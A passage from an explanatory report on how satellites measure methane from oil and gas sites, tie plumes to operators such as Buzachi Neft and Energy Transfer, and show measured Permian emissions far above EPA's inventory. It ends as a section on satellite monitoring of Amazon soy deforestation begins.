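The 3,114 sites in GHGSat's survey emitted an estimated 8.3 million tonnes of methane a year. Jervis and colleagues compared this with the Global Fuel Exploitation Inventory, a worldwide map of estimated emissions from oil, gas and coal. The survey's total was 12 percent of the inventory's, or 24 percent of the inventory's total for the areas the satellites observed.

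IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts emissions from fossil fuel operations at 124 million tonnes a year. The 8.3 million tonnes that satellites detected is about 7 percent of that total, compared with 12 percent of the first inventory, which implies that the first inventory's total is only about 69 million tonnes. The two totals differ by some 55 million tonnes, more than six times what the satellites detected. They cover different years, but that can't explain much of the gap.

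Small leaks may account for only part of the other 76 percent in the places GHGSat observed, and some of it may be an error in the inventory. The survey matched the inventory well across countries but only weakly across squares about 20 kilometres wide, so the inventory may assign emissions to the wrong places.

### The dispute over small leaks

Satellites like Tanager-1 could eventually account for most methane emissions if most come from super-emitters, but they could detect every super-emitter and still miss most of the gas if it comes mainly from many small leaks. Studies in the United States disagree about which source emits more.

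The IEA describes a study that continuously monitored 940 production facilities in seven US basins with fixed sensors. Sources below 100 kilograms an hour released 80 to 90 percent of the methane, and super-emitters released 10 to 20 percent. The IEA also describes an airborne study of the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, which found more than 500 super-emitter events at about 300 sources that the aircraft observed repeatedly. These events accounted for roughly half (37 to 73 percent) of the basin's emissions. MethaneSAT's review of 2025 cites a study led by the Environmental Defense Fund, the nonprofit behind the satellite, which attributed 30 percent of the methane from onshore oil and gas in the continental United States to sources above 100 kilograms an hour.

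Differences between basins explain part of the disagreement. Duren and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly a million measurements, most of them from aircraft, in which super-emitters' share ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the basin. An estimate of half is ordinary within that range, but 10 to 20 percent across seven basins is at or below the bottom of it, so the choice of basin probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

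The choice of sites also matters because the fixed sensors were at production facilities, while many large leaks are elsewhere. Pipeline leaks made up almost 40 percent of the emissions from the roughly 200 highly persistent oil and gas sources that Tanager-1 had identified by January 2026. Companies also have to allow sensors onto their sites, and those that agree may manage their leaks better than others.

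Even a random sample can miss super-emitters because there are so few of them. If 10,000 sites in a basin each leaked 5 kilograms of methane an hour and five others each leaked 10,000 kilograms an hour, those five would account for half of the leaked methane. Yet a random sample of 940 sites would have a 61 percent chance of including none of the five, and the estimate of the super-emitters' share would then be zero.

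Aircraft surveys may overestimate emissions. They sample a few days, usually in daylight, so if crews do most of their planned venting during working hours, the flights will overstate venting's share of emissions. Fixed sensors also cover nights and days with little venting.

Finally, the studies may not count the same thing. Ten leaks of 20 kilograms an hour at one site count as a super-emitter if the researcher adds up the emissions from each site, but not if the researcher counts each leak separately. A tank that releases 1,200 kilograms in one hour and nothing for the rest of the day is far above the super-emitter threshold during that hour, but its average over the day, 50 kilograms an hour, is below it.

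All three results could be roughly right for the sites and hours they covered. The 30 percent figure seems the most useful for the country as a whole because it is the only one meant to represent all onshore production. If it is right, satellites with a threshold near 100 kilograms an hour cannot measure most of the methane from US oil and gas, however often they pass over. Regional maps include the small leaks, but they combine the emissions of every company in the area. Pollution Online (2026) reports plans for a specialized Tanager that would detect a larger share of individual leaks and some spread-out emissions.

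### Could a company exploit the gaps?

Satellite orbits are predictable, so a company could time planned venting, such as emptying a length of pipe before maintenance, for when no satellite is overhead. It can't do this with leaks it doesn't know about. Oil and gas operators told Carbon Mapper that about half of the emissions it had found at their facilities were fixable. The other half presumably includes some gas they released on purpose and could have released at another hour.

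Companies can't easily time daytime venting to avoid a particular satellite. Tanager-1 can point up to 30 degrees to either side of its path, so a company that knows the orbit still doesn't know which sites the satellite will image. GHGSat has 14 satellites, which further shortens the periods when a company could vent unobserved. But none of these satellites can detect methane vented at night.

The satellite surveys provide no evidence on whether companies time methane releases to avoid detection, because the surveys have no night measurements to compare with the daytime ones. With sensors that work around the clock, or aircraft that carry their own laser light, researchers could check whether releases are more common after dark or under cloud than when a satellite could detect them. A difference would not prove evasion, because a company might have safety or staffing reasons for its schedule.

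Oil companies burn unwanted gas in flares, and satellites with heat sensors can find an open flame at night. An enclosed flare burns the gas inside a metal chamber, so the flame is much harder to detect from above. Unburned methane still escapes from the top, and a methane satellite can measure it if there is enough. A flare that receives 5,000 kilograms of methane an hour and burns 98 percent of it releases 100 kilograms an hour, which is right at Tanager-1's detection threshold. If the flare burns only 90 percent, it releases 500 kilograms an hour, and the satellite would probably detect the plume on a clear day.

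Enclosing a flare therefore does more to hide how much gas a company burns than to hide a flare that is working badly. It also makes a plume harder to explain, because observers can't check, as they can with an open flare, whether the flame has gone out, a common cause of large releases. Companies have ordinary reasons to enclose flares, including reducing glare and noise for neighbours and burning gas more completely, so an enclosure alone is not evidence that a company wants to avoid detection.

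## Tracing a methane plume to a company

Analysts who find a plume know where the methane is, but not which company it came from. Attribution means linking a measured event to a company, and for methane it has five levels: region, facility, piece of equipment, operator and owner. The operator runs the site, but one or more other companies may own it, and they may or may not count its methane in the emissions they report. Analysts need records beyond the methane image to establish each level.

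| Level | Record needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Region | outlines of oil and gas fields | governments, mostly in public |
| Facility | infrastructure maps and detailed images of the ground | mapping services, satellite companies, regulators |
| Piece of equipment | a site plan or an inspection | the operator |
| Operator | registers of wells, pipelines and permits | regulators, who may not publish them |
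| Owner that reports the emissions | shareholdings, and each owner's rules for counting emissions | the owners, in filings and annual reports |

Outsiders can often trace a plume to a facility on their own. To name its operator or owner, they depend on what governments publish and companies disclose, so attributing a plume to a company is usually less independent than measuring it.

### From a region to a facility

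Separate leaks can look like one plume to an instrument with large pixels. On 18 June 2021, TROPOMI recorded what looked like a single plume over Russia. Images from two satellites with smaller pixels showed two leaks 30 kilometres apart on a gas pipeline, according to *Daily detection and quantification of methane leaks using Sentinel-3* (2022).

Smaller pixels can also help trace a regional plume to a single site. In May 2019, TROPOMI observed a release of about 372 tonnes an hour near a pipeline in northern Mexico. *Geostationary satellite observations of extreme and transient methane emissions* describes how a Sentinel-2 image from the day before led to one block valve station. At such a station, the pipeline's operator can close off a section of pipe and release the gas in it.

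When pixels are 25 to 30 metres across, analysts can usually identify the facility from the start of the plume, where the gas is most concentrated. Duren and colleagues set a requirement that 90 percent of points in a Tanager-1 image lie within 30 metres of their true position, and report errors well below that. A well pad, the cleared ground around one or more wells, is often 100 metres or more across, so an error of 30 metres seldom places a plume on the wrong pad. Carbon Mapper's analysts compare the plume with infrastructure maps and with ordinary images with 5-metre pixels. If the site is still unclear, they can request an image with pixels smaller than a metre. They publish a plume only if they can connect it to a credible source on the ground.

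Analysts sometimes can't trace a methane plume to a company. Methane can drift away from its source and collect downwind, leaving no trail back. A shift in the wind can bend a plume across a neighbouring site, and plumes from several sites can merge. Where two companies' well pads adjoin, a small position error could place the leak on the wrong pad. More images help because plumes from the same leak change direction with the wind but start at the same spot.

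Identifying the equipment is harder, since a tank, a compressor and an unlit flare may all stand within a pixel or two. Aircraft flying at 3 to 8 kilometres can map plumes with pixels of 3 to 8 metres, which is sometimes enough. Satellite analysts need a site with a simple layout or some other clue. *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues, 2022) traced one of the world's largest methane hotspots, on Turkmenistan's west coast, to 29 emitters. Most of the plumes came from unlit flares venting gas, according to Baker's *Turkmenistan remains ‘hotspot’ for methane emissions, according to satellite data*.

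Analysts can know which facility released a plume and still be unsure of the release rate. On 11 September 2024, three satellites observed a plume from the same Turkmen compressor station within 80 minutes. *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) reports estimates of 18.5, 12.3 and 37.7 tonnes an hour. The release rate may have changed between passes, or the estimate from the noisiest instrument may have been too low.

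### Pipelines and persistent leaks

Carbon Mapper calls a source highly persistent if it lasts for months or years. Its *Global Data to Drive Local Methane Action* (2026) reports that by November 2025 it had found more than 150 such sources in the oil and gas sector, which together released over 2 million tonnes of methane a year. That is an average of about 1.5 tonnes an hour each. Pipeline leaks account for a large share of the gas from such sources.

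Pipeline leaks are among the hardest to trace to a company. Pipelines are often buried, several may run side by side, and one may carry gas from many producers. A producer whose gas escapes from another company's pipeline did not cause the leak, though it may have chosen that pipeline.

In October 2024, Tanager-1 detected a methane plume of about 7,100 kilograms an hour in the Texas part of the Permian Basin. Ordinary images showed that the ground within 30 metres of the plume's origin had suddenly darkened shortly before. Duren and colleagues thought liquids might have spilled from a gathering pipeline, which carries gas away from wells. State and federal agencies contacted the operator, which confirmed the leak by reporting that it had repaired it.

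### The UCLA rankings

The STOP Methane Project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has tried to name the operators of the world's largest leaks. Its researchers rank sites using Carbon Mapper's results from Tanager-1 and EMIT, rather than measurements of their own, then search public records for the companies that run the sites.

The worldwide oil and gas list ranks sites by average release rate and leaves out any that the instruments observed only once. The average counts each observation without a plume as zero, according to STOP Methane Project's *Spotlight on the Top 25 Plumes in '25* (2025). The final data for 2025 contained 4,404 plumes from 2,489 sites, according to Legal Planet's *We are Hitting a Major Methane Milestone* (2026). The top 25 sites averaged between 3.7 and 10.5 tonnes of methane an hour. Fifteen were in Turkmenistan, five in Venezuela, three in Iran,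 and one each in Pakistan and Texas. The largest was near Esenguly in Turkmenistan, where one plume in December reached 18 tonnes an hour.

A separate list, UCLA's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025*, covers US oil and gas. It included a site only if the instruments detected methane there at least three times during the year and in at least half of their observations. According to Duren and colleagues, only about 30 percent of the sources of all kinds that Tanager-1 had detected more than once worldwide met the 50 percent standard. These criteria exclude most brief releases that happened to coincide with a satellite pass, but also some very large sources that the satellites seldom observed. Seven of the ten sites are in Texas, and the others are in Louisiana and Oklahoma.

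*Spotlight on the Top 25 Methane Plumes in 2025* (2026), a list of landfills from UCLA's STOP Methane Project, gives the fullest account of how the project's researchers search for operators. For a landfill near Istanbul, they matched the plume's coordinates to those on the operator's website. For one in İzmir, where the map showed no operator, they used press reports of court cases and residents' complaints. They call each operator they identify a "potentially responsible operator" and ask readers to send corrections.

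Researchers identified the operators in Turkmenistan partly by elimination. They concluded that two state companies, Türkmengaz and Türkmennebit, almost certainly operated all 15 sites, because Italy's Eni, the only known foreign operator in the region, said it ran none of them. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that Eni's statement is true and that no other operator was overlooked.

The Texas site is near the town of Stanton. UCLA researchers concluded that the methane most likely came from one of two facilities that the pipeline company Energy Transfer operates, according to Gizmodo's *Satellite Images Reveal Mega-Leaks of Potent Greenhouse Gas*. The campaign group Greenpeace identifies them as the Red Lake and Lenorah gas plants. The operator is more certain than the facility because Energy Transfer operates both plants.

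The release rate is weaker evidence. Greenpeace USA's *Energy Transfer Flare* reports that the site's average of 5.5 tonnes an hour is based on four observations, two of which showed no methane. One of the two detections, on 8 August 2025, was 21.5 tonnes an hour. If the average weights all four observations equally, the other detection was only about half a tonne an hour, and the site's place in the ranking depends almost entirely on a single image. Two detections would not have been enough to qualify the site for UCLA's US list.

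Greenpeace also searched a Texas state database of pollution events and found no entry for either plant on the two dates. The missing entries would be damaging if the company was required to report such a release there, but Greenpeace doesn't establish that it was. The entries Greenpeace cites from a later event list carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, not methane. Energy Transfer did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

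### The Karaturun East blowout

On 9 June 2023, gas burst from exploration well 303 at Karaturun East, a remote field in western Kazakhstan, and caught fire. Crews did not bring the well under control until 25 December. The French company Kayrros found large methane plumes in satellite data, and researchers in the Netherlands and Spain checked its analysis. They saw high concentrations on 115 occasions and estimated that 127,000 tonnes had escaped, according to BBC's *Kazakhstan* (2024). That averages nearly 27 tonnes an hour.

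*Space Based Tools Characterize Major Gas Leak*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports that the published study estimated the leak at about 131,000 tonnes of methane. *Methane Leak in Kazakhstan Last Year Smashed All Negative Records* (Sorbello, 2024) gives 134,000 tonnes, a small difference for this kind of estimate.

Attribution was unusually easy because the well was isolated and visibly on fire, and its owner, Buzachi Neft, confirmed the accident in a statement on 1 August 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Scientists Say They’ve Detected a Huge Methane Leak in Kazakhstan*. But the company said that the well held a "negligible" amount of gas, that any methane would have burned as it came out, and that the white plumes were water vapour. It also commissioned research, which it did not let the BBC see, and said the findings suggested that the satellites had registered water vapour as methane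 and that the scientists had ignored methane already in the air.

These objections are weak. Luis Guanter of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, one of the researchers, said the team had tested for interference from water vapour and smoke and found none. Their method detects plumes that stand out from their surroundings, so methane already spread through the air would not appear as one. Five instruments that measure methane in different ways gave consistent results. The fire does not refute the measurements, because the satellites measured methane that had not burned.

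Buzachi Neft also argued that there could not have been much methane at the well, because burning charges fired there had not ignited a gas cloud. But methane burns in air only at concentrations of roughly 5 to 15 percent, and a plume can contain a lot of gas at much lower concentrations.

Ground measurements also provided evidence against the company. The regional ecology department found methane above the legal limit on ten occasions between June and September, and at 50 times the limit in the hours after the blowout. Even if the satellite estimate were ten times too high, about 13,000 tonnes would have escaped, which is not negligible.

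Sorbello reports that in March 2024 the deputy ecology minister, Zhomart Aliyev, said no methane had entered the atmosphere. Officials still penalised Buzachi Neft for pollution. Kazinform's *Buzachi Neft to face fine of KZT350mln over major methane leak* (2024) reports a planned fine of over 350 million tenge, while Interfax's *Kazakh oil producer Buzachi Neft fined $1.1 mln for pollution* quotes Aliyev as saying the fine exceeded 500 million tenge.

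An official investigation found that Buzachi Neft had not supervised the drilling properly and blamed a subcontractor, Zaman Energo, for numerous failures. Satellite measurements could not have shown how to divide the blame between the two companies. Buzachi Neft has kept its interest in the field. In January 2026 it submitted an addition to its development plan for environmental review, according to the Mangistau Region Department of Ecology's *Заключение об определении сферы охвата оценки воздействия на окружающую среду*, a decision on the scope of that review.

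### Flares at part-owned fields

At Karaturun East, the company denied the emissions. Large oil companies can instead leave emissions out of their figures by counting only the sites they operate. In 2022 the BBC used satellite data to measure gas flaring at fields that oil majors part-owned but did not operate, and found that the majors had left it out of their own figures.

Companies commonly choose between two rules for accounting for emissions. Under operational control, a company counts all emissions from the sites it runs and none from other sites. Under equity share, it counts a share of each site's emissions equal to its ownership stake.

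Kashagan, an oil field in Kazakhstan's part of the Caspian Sea, illustrates the difference between equity-share and operational-control reporting. A joint company called NCOC operates the field. The Times of Central Asia lists seven shareholders, of which Shell, Total, ExxonMobil and Eni's subsidiary Agip own 16.807 percent each. Suppose the field's flares released a million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. Under equity share, Shell would report about 168,000 tonnes, and the four companies together about 672,000. Under operational control, NCOC would report the full million and the four companies would report zero.

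The regulator may also deal only with the operator. In 2024 NCOC paid about 12.4 billion tenge, or $27.7 million, for flaring and for discharging untreated water, according to the Caspian Policy Center. Its shareholders, including Shell, ultimately bear such costs, but anyone searching for penalties under Shell's name could miss this one.

If a major's figure covers only the sites it operates, a satellite measurement of a flare at a field it co-owns but doesn't operate therefore shows how much the figure leaves out, not that the figure is false. The same measurement could contradict a company that claimed to count its share of emissions from every field it has a stake in, provided the ownership records were correct and the gap was larger than the measurement error.

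### Enough to ask, or enough to contradict

A probable match is enough to ask a company for an explanation, because the company can check what its equipment was doing at that hour. It is not enough to accuse the company, because even if each name on a list of 25 had a 95 percent chance of being right, on average about one would be wrong.

To contradict a company's claim, outsiders need a plume that starts at an identified site, a reliable record of who ran that site that day, and a claim that covers the site's emissions. They had all three at Karaturun East, and the estimated emissions were so large that the uncertainty hardly mattered. For the Stanton plume, they probably have the right company, but Energy Transfer would have to identify the plant that released the gas, and Greenpeace cites no company methane figure for those dates to check against the measurement.

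## When measured emissions disagree with reported ones

Outsiders can rarely tie methane to a named company as firmly as they did at Karaturun East. More often, they measure emissions from a whole oil and gas region and find that the total differs from the official figure. If the official figure is lower, people tend to call the gap underreporting, whether it comes from an honest calculation or from fraud.

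### What underreporting can mean

A company underreports when it publishes a figure lower than what its operations released over the same period. Suppose a company reports 100 tonnes of methane for a year in which its site released 400. It may have followed the prescribed method, but with an emission factor that was too low for its leaking valves. Or the valves may have released 100 tonnes, and a tank hatch that blew open may have released another 300 that the rules did not require the company to report. The company may also have measured 400 tonnes and reported 100 anyway.

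A company has made a false statement only if it reported a number it knew to be wrong. A company that used the prescribed method, or left out an exempt source, may have complied with the law.

A satellite would measure the same 400 tonnes in each case, so to find the cause, someone has to repeat the company's calculation, check which sources the rules cover, or read the company's internal measurements. Investigators needed legal powers to read BP's. The first step, though, is to check that the measurement and the report cover the same area and period, because if they don't, there may be no underreporting to explain.

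### MethaneSAT's results

In February 2026, eight months after losing the satellite, MethaneSAT's team published its first worldwide assessment. It used 221 scenes of 45 regions that together produce about half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Total methane emissions were 50 percent higher than in two widely used inventories, the EPA's for the United States and the global database EDGAR.

The inventories were too low only in some regions. Where gas made up at least 20 percent of the energy produced, measured emissions were three times the inventory figure. In regions that produced mostly oil, they were 30 percent below it. If these figures all compare totals, the regions with more gas account for about 35 percent of the methane in the inventories but 70 percent of the methane the satellite measured.

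Companies trying to hide emissions would have no reason to overstate them in oil regions. Emission factors that assume similar equipment everywhere would likely produce errors in both directions. MethaneSAT's team also attributes the discrepancies to these factors, along with small, scattered sources that are hard for other satellites to measure. For most of the 45 regions, though, the comparison is little evidence of any company's honesty or dishonesty, because a global database like EDGAR is a researchers' estimate, not a sum of company reports.

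The IEA describes the same satellite's data as covering about 23 basins in 16 countries and roughly a third of global oil and gas production. That is consistent with coverage of half of onshore production, because 30 percent of production is offshore and half of the remainder is about 35 percent of the total. The number of places depends partly on how basins are divided. In *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas mitigation*, Omara, Williams and colleagues use 34 regions. They list the Omani and Emirati parts of one basin separately and divide the Widyan Basin in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia into two regions, while the IEA treats Widyan as one basin. Such choices probably don't explain the whole difference between 23 and 45, and the IEA may have used an earlier release of the data.

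Researchers had found similar gaps in the United States before MethaneSAT. In March 2024, a Stanford-led team published an analysis of nearly a million measurements, mostly from aircraft, over six regions. Gas Outlook's *Methane emissions from oil and gas 3x higher than official estimates* reports that the regions lost almost 3 percent of the gas they produced, compared with EPA's estimate of about 1 percent. Loss rates ranged from 0.75 percent in Pennsylvania's part of the Appalachian Basin to 9.6 percent in New Mexico's part of the Permian.

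The Stanford earth scientist Rob Jackson, who took no part in the MethaneSAT assessment, told Inside Climate News that it confirmed more than a decade of research (*MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*). He also criticised it for giving a single intensity figure for each basin without an uncertainty range. Three months later, the team published ranges for six of the regions in a peer-reviewed study.

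### The Permian Basin: 410 tonnes an hour against 104

The Permian Basin had the highest emissions in the February assessment, about 410 tonnes of methane an hour. EPA's inventory gives 104, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America’s Biggest Oil Field*.

The peer-reviewed study *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) compared the satellite's results with EPA's inventory only for the area the satellite observed. It also separated oil and gas emissions from those of farms, landfills and other sources, estimated at about a tenth of the Permian's methane. Its estimate for oil and gas was 408 tonnes an hour (95 percent confidence interval 303 to 516). Even the lowest value in that interval is nearly three times EPA's figure.

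The satellite measured the basin in 2024 and 2025, but the version of EPA's inventory that maps emissions by location is for 2020. EPA's press office told Gizmodo that the satellite's data did not overlap in time with any methane figures the agency had published. The objection is fair because the Permian has grown quickly, and emissions might have grown with it.

Data from another satellite provide a test of the objection. *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions from the Permian* (2025) used TROPOMI data to estimate the basin's weekly oil and gas emissions from 2019 to 2023. Emissions averaged 4 million tonnes a year, give or take 1.1 million, and changed little from year to year. That average is about 457 tonnes an hour, so the gap already existed in 2020.

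An up-to-date inventory would still narrow the gap, because inventories based on emission factors rise with production. Over the same years, the share of gas lost fell from 5.2 to 3.2 percent while emissions stayed level, so gas production rose by roughly 60 percent. If EPA's figure of 104 tonnes had risen by as much, it would be about 170 tonnes, and the satellite's figure would be 2.4 times EPA's instead of four times. An outdated inventory can therefore explain part of the fourfold difference, but not most of the methane missing from the inventory.

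Another objection is that a few observations cannot represent a whole year. The Environmental Defense Fund combined nine observations of the Permian. Each reflects emissions over at most the previous 28 hours, so together they cover no more than 252 hours, or 3 percent of a year. Timing also matters because the TROPOMI study found emissions about 50 percent higher in winter than in summer.

This objection can be decisive for a single site, where adding or removing one observation can double the estimate for the year. It is much weaker for a basin with many thousands of sites, where some begin leaking as others stop. Seasonal differences can't explain the gap either. If emissions stayed at the winter rate for half the year and the summer rate for the other half, measuring only in winter would make the annual estimate 20 percent too high. Correcting for that would lower 410 to about 340. Williams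 and colleagues also repeated their calculation with single scenes removed, and the results held up.

### How the denominator changes methane intensity

Total emissions are a poor way to compare basins of different sizes, so companies and researchers often use methane intensity, the methane released divided by the amount of fuel produced. Under the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, a voluntary agreement, 56 companies have pledged to cut their intensity to 0.2 percent of marketed gas by 2030. MethaneSAT's team found basin intensities from about 0.6 percent to more than 20 percent, all above that goal. Only three of the basins that mainly produce gas were below 1 percent.

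These measurements do not show that anyone has broken the pledge. Its deadline is 2030, and many companies in the basins never signed it. It covers only upstream operations, mainly wells and the equipment around them, while the satellite's figures also include pipelines and processing plants. In the Stanford-led study, pipelines, plants and similar facilities released about half of the methane. If the same were true in the Permian, the February assessment's 2.4 percent would fall to 1.2 percent for upstream operations, which is still six times the goal.

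The choice of denominator can matter as much as the measurement. Williams and colleagues calculated each region's methane intensity in two ways, as the percentage of methane released relative to the methane in the gas that companies sold, and as kilograms of methane released per gigajoule of all the energy they sold, including oil.

| Region | Percent of marketed gas | Kilograms per gigajoule of oil and gas | Gas as a share of energy sold (calculated) |
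|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle Ford, US and Mexico | 2.4 | 0.21 | about 60% |
| Permian, US | 2.6 | 0.16 | about 40% |
| Amu Darya, Turkmenistan | 2.9 | 0.40 | about 95% |
| Amu Darya, Uzbekistan | 3.7 | 0.51 | about 95% |
| San Joaquin, US | 12.1 | 0.42 | about 25% |
| Zagros Foldbelt, Iran and Iraq | 18.6 | 0.16 | about 6% |

The Zagros region is the worst of the six by the first measure and ties for the best by the second. A gigajoule of gas contains about 14.6 kilograms of methane if the gas is 80 percent methane, as Williams and colleagues assume. The region loses 18.6 percent of that, or 2.7 kilograms, for every gigajoule of gas it sells. But it sells mostly oil, and dividing the same methane by the energy in both its oil and its gas gives only 0.16 kilograms per gigajoule. An oil company would prefer the second measure, while a gas buyer who wants to know how much gas escapes per unit delivered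 would use the first.

MethaneSAT's team uses 0.033 kilograms per gigajoule as equivalent to the 0.2 percent goal. Omara and colleagues explain that the two are equal only for a field that produces only gas. In the Zagros region, a rate of 0.033 would mean losing the equivalent of nearly 4 percent of the gas sold. Omara and colleagues also calculate that a field that sells only oil and flares all its gas, destroying 98 percent of the methane, would release just 0.017 kilograms per gigajoule. It would meet the energy-based goal while wasting all its gas, and its losses could not be calculated as a percentage of marketed gas because it markets none.

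Smaller choices also change the result. The Environmental Defense Fund assumed in its calculation for the San Joaquin basin that marketed gas is 90 percent methane. Assuming 80 percent instead would raise an intensity of 2.4 percent to 2.7 percent with the same satellite measurements. Some studies divide by all the gas extracted, not only the gas sold, which gives a lower percentage wherever companies flare or reuse a lot of it.

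Methane intensity can fall without any reduction in emissions, as it did in the Permian between 2019 and 2023, so a company that pledges a lower intensity can keep its promise by producing more. Intensity is also not a fully independent measurement, because the satellite supplies only the methane data. The production figures come from Wood Mackenzie, a commercial data firm, and are based on reported sales.

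Comparisons between neighbouring areas avoid some of these difficulties, because the same instrument and assumptions apply to both. In the Delaware Basin, a part of the Permian that crosses the state line, Williams and colleagues found a loss of 1.0 percent on the New Mexico side and 2.8 percent on the Texas side. Across the whole Permian, Texas's intensity was more than twice New Mexico's by either denominator. New Mexico requires companies to capture 98 percent of their gas by the end of 2026, and Texas has no such rule. MethaneSAT's team attributes the difference to this rule, which is plausible. The TROPOMI study also found that New Mexico's intensity fell by more than half between 2019 and 2023, though newer equipment could have contributed.

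### The Senate inquiry

On 18 March 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wrote to the eight largest producers in the Permian: EOG Resources, ConocoPhillips, Occidental Petroleum, ExxonMobil, Diamondback Energy, Devon Energy, Chevron and Mewbourne Oil. Whitehouse is the senior Democrat on the Environment and Public Works Committee, which Republicans control, so he could not compel the companies to answer.

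The letter to Diamondback, published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), asks what the company is doing about methane in the Permian Basin, how it measures its emissions, and what it estimates them to be there. It also requests the basis for that estimate, including any flights, sensors or satellite data, and the underlying documents. These are the right questions for distinguishing a poor method from a false statement, because if a company's own flights had found four times the methane it reported, the documents would show it. The companies had two weeks to answer.

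The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's press release, *Recent satellite data show methane emissions four times higher than industry reports*, claims more than the evidence supports because it treats EPA's inventory as if it were the companies' reports. EPA combines those reports with other estimates, and the letter more carefully calls the inventory "informed by" industry data. The satellite's measurement contradicts the inventory's total for the basin, which could be wrong even if all eight companies had reported accurately.

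Two of the eight companies responded to Inside Climate News' *Senator Launches Investigation Into Methane Pollution in the Permian Basin*. Chevron said it appreciated the senator's interest and looked forward to working with him. EOG sent its 2024 sustainability report, which gives its methane emissions as 0.04 percent of its US gas production. Neither reply included an estimate for the Permian.

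EOG's figure is one-sixtieth of the basin's 2.4 percent, but both could be correct. If a company produced 5 percent of the basin's gas and lost 0.04 percent of it, the other producers would only have to lose about 2.5 percent on average for the basin to reach 2.4. A very good operator may not be visible in a basin average, and it would be unfair to hold such a company responsible for its neighbours' leaks or for a pipeline it doesn't own. But only a limited number of companies can use this defence, because if the producers of half the gas lost only 0.04 percent, the rest would have to lose nearly 4.8 percent.

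A regional map can't show whether EOG is one of the low-emitting operators. Satellites that image single plumes could check its sites individually, but they would miss small leaks, which could be enough to push its emissions rate above 0.04 percent.

Measured emissions from the Permian remain several times the official figure. S&P Global Energy, a research and data firm, attributed the discrepancy to the way the EPA requires companies to report. The firm had concluded in 2025 that Permian emissions fell by nearly 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but such a fall can't explain the discrepancy.

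### The fight over Subpart W

If S&P Global is right about the cause, the remedy is to change the reporting rules, which EPA had already done. Subpart W, the part of the federal reporting program that covers oil and gas, applied to nearly 2,300 facilities in 2023. A revision that took effect on 1 January 2025 changed the calculation methods and added sources that companies could previously leave out, including super-emitter events and some equipment that controls gas pressure and flow.

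Industry insiders expected the reported numbers to rise. Santarsiero quotes an energy analyst who told a private trade meeting in 2023 that "things that historically potentially had gone unreported will now have to be reported," and called this a major public relations headache. The remark is good evidence that omitted sources caused some of the gap, but it does not show that companies had broken the old rules, which did not require them to report those sources.

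The first reports under the new rules, for 2025, could have shown how much of the Permian gap came from the old rules. If reported emissions in the basin had risen fourfold, as one consultant expected for some companies, the old methods and omissions would explain nearly all of the gap. A rise of 16 percent, the other forecast, would have left most of the gap unexplained.

EPA had meanwhile begun to undo the revision. In March 2025 it announced that it would reconsider the new rules, and EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2025) cites the burden on smaller producers and a lack of flexibility about companies' own measurements. In September, according to an EPA fact sheet (2025), the agency proposed to end reporting by local gas distributors permanently and to suspend it until 2034 for the other nine segments of the oil and gas industry. It could not abolish reporting for those nine segments,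 as it proposed to do for most other industries, because Congress had required it in 2022.

Companies' greenhouse gas reports for 2025 were due on 31 March 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to 30 October to give the agency time to decide whether companies would have to file them. The agency had still not made a final decision in August.

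Many oil and gas companies wanted the program to continue, and ExxonMobil, Shell and the industry's main trade groups publicly asked EPA to keep it. Records that the National Security Archive (2026) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show some of their reasons. In January 2025 the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, told EPA's transition team that its members relied on the agency's data to show their progress in cutting methane. Investors and customers ask for such figures, and a company's claim is more convincing when it comes from a government database. The association also preferred one federal system to several conflicting ones. The American Petroleum Institute added that companies use the data to support claims for tax credits, and European buyers increasingly want to know how much methane the gas they import has released.

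The same groups wanted changes to the methane rules. The gas association asked EPA to let companies rely more on emission factors they had derived themselves and on advanced measurement technology. A factor based on a company's own equipment should be more accurate than a national average, but a company that may choose between the two can use whichever is lower. The proposal would improve reporting only if companies had to use all their measurements, including the ones that found large leaks.

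Companies also had a financial reason to want low figures. The 2022 law created a charge on methane above a set level, calculated from the emissions that companies report under Subpart W. Congress has since postponed the charge until 2034.

The industry was divided. The oil producer Continental Resources wanted the program abolished. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, objected that thousands of small producers would have to pay for complicated calculations just to confirm that they were too small to report. Those exemptions matter for the comparison with satellites because small producers own many of the old, low-output wells. MethaneSAT's team calculated that in the producing areas of eight US basins, places with less than 7 percent of production released 40 percent of the methane.

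Limits on the emissions themselves are a separate matter. In late October 2026, President Trump said his administration was ending a rule meant to cut methane from oil and gas drilling, according to NPR's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026).

If EPA suspends reporting until 2034, outsiders can still measure emissions in the Permian, but they will have no current company reports to EPA to compare with their results. Santarsiero reports that EPA staff worried in 2025 that outside groups would publish their own inventories, with less documentation and review. A centre at the University of Texas at Austin is developing a voluntary replacement for the federal program. Companies with low emissions would have good reason to take part, but those with the most to hide could stay out.

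## Forest loss seen from space and the Amazon soy pledge

A promise to buy no soy from newly cleared forest is easier to check than a company's methane report, because a single purchase from such land breaks it. Satellite images can show when the forest disappeared and when soy replaced it, but not who bought the crop. For almost 20 years, Brazil's main soy traders used these images to enforce the Amazon Soy Moratorium, their joint promise not to buy such soy. The monitoring worked, but the traders abandoned the moratorium in January 2026.

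### How satellites detect clearing

Leaves absorb most red light and reflect most near-infrared light, while bare soil reflects more red and less near-infrared. Analysts compare images of the same place from different dates and look for pixels that have changed from the leaf pattern to the soil pattern. They need the earlier image because a new clearing and an old pasture can look alike.

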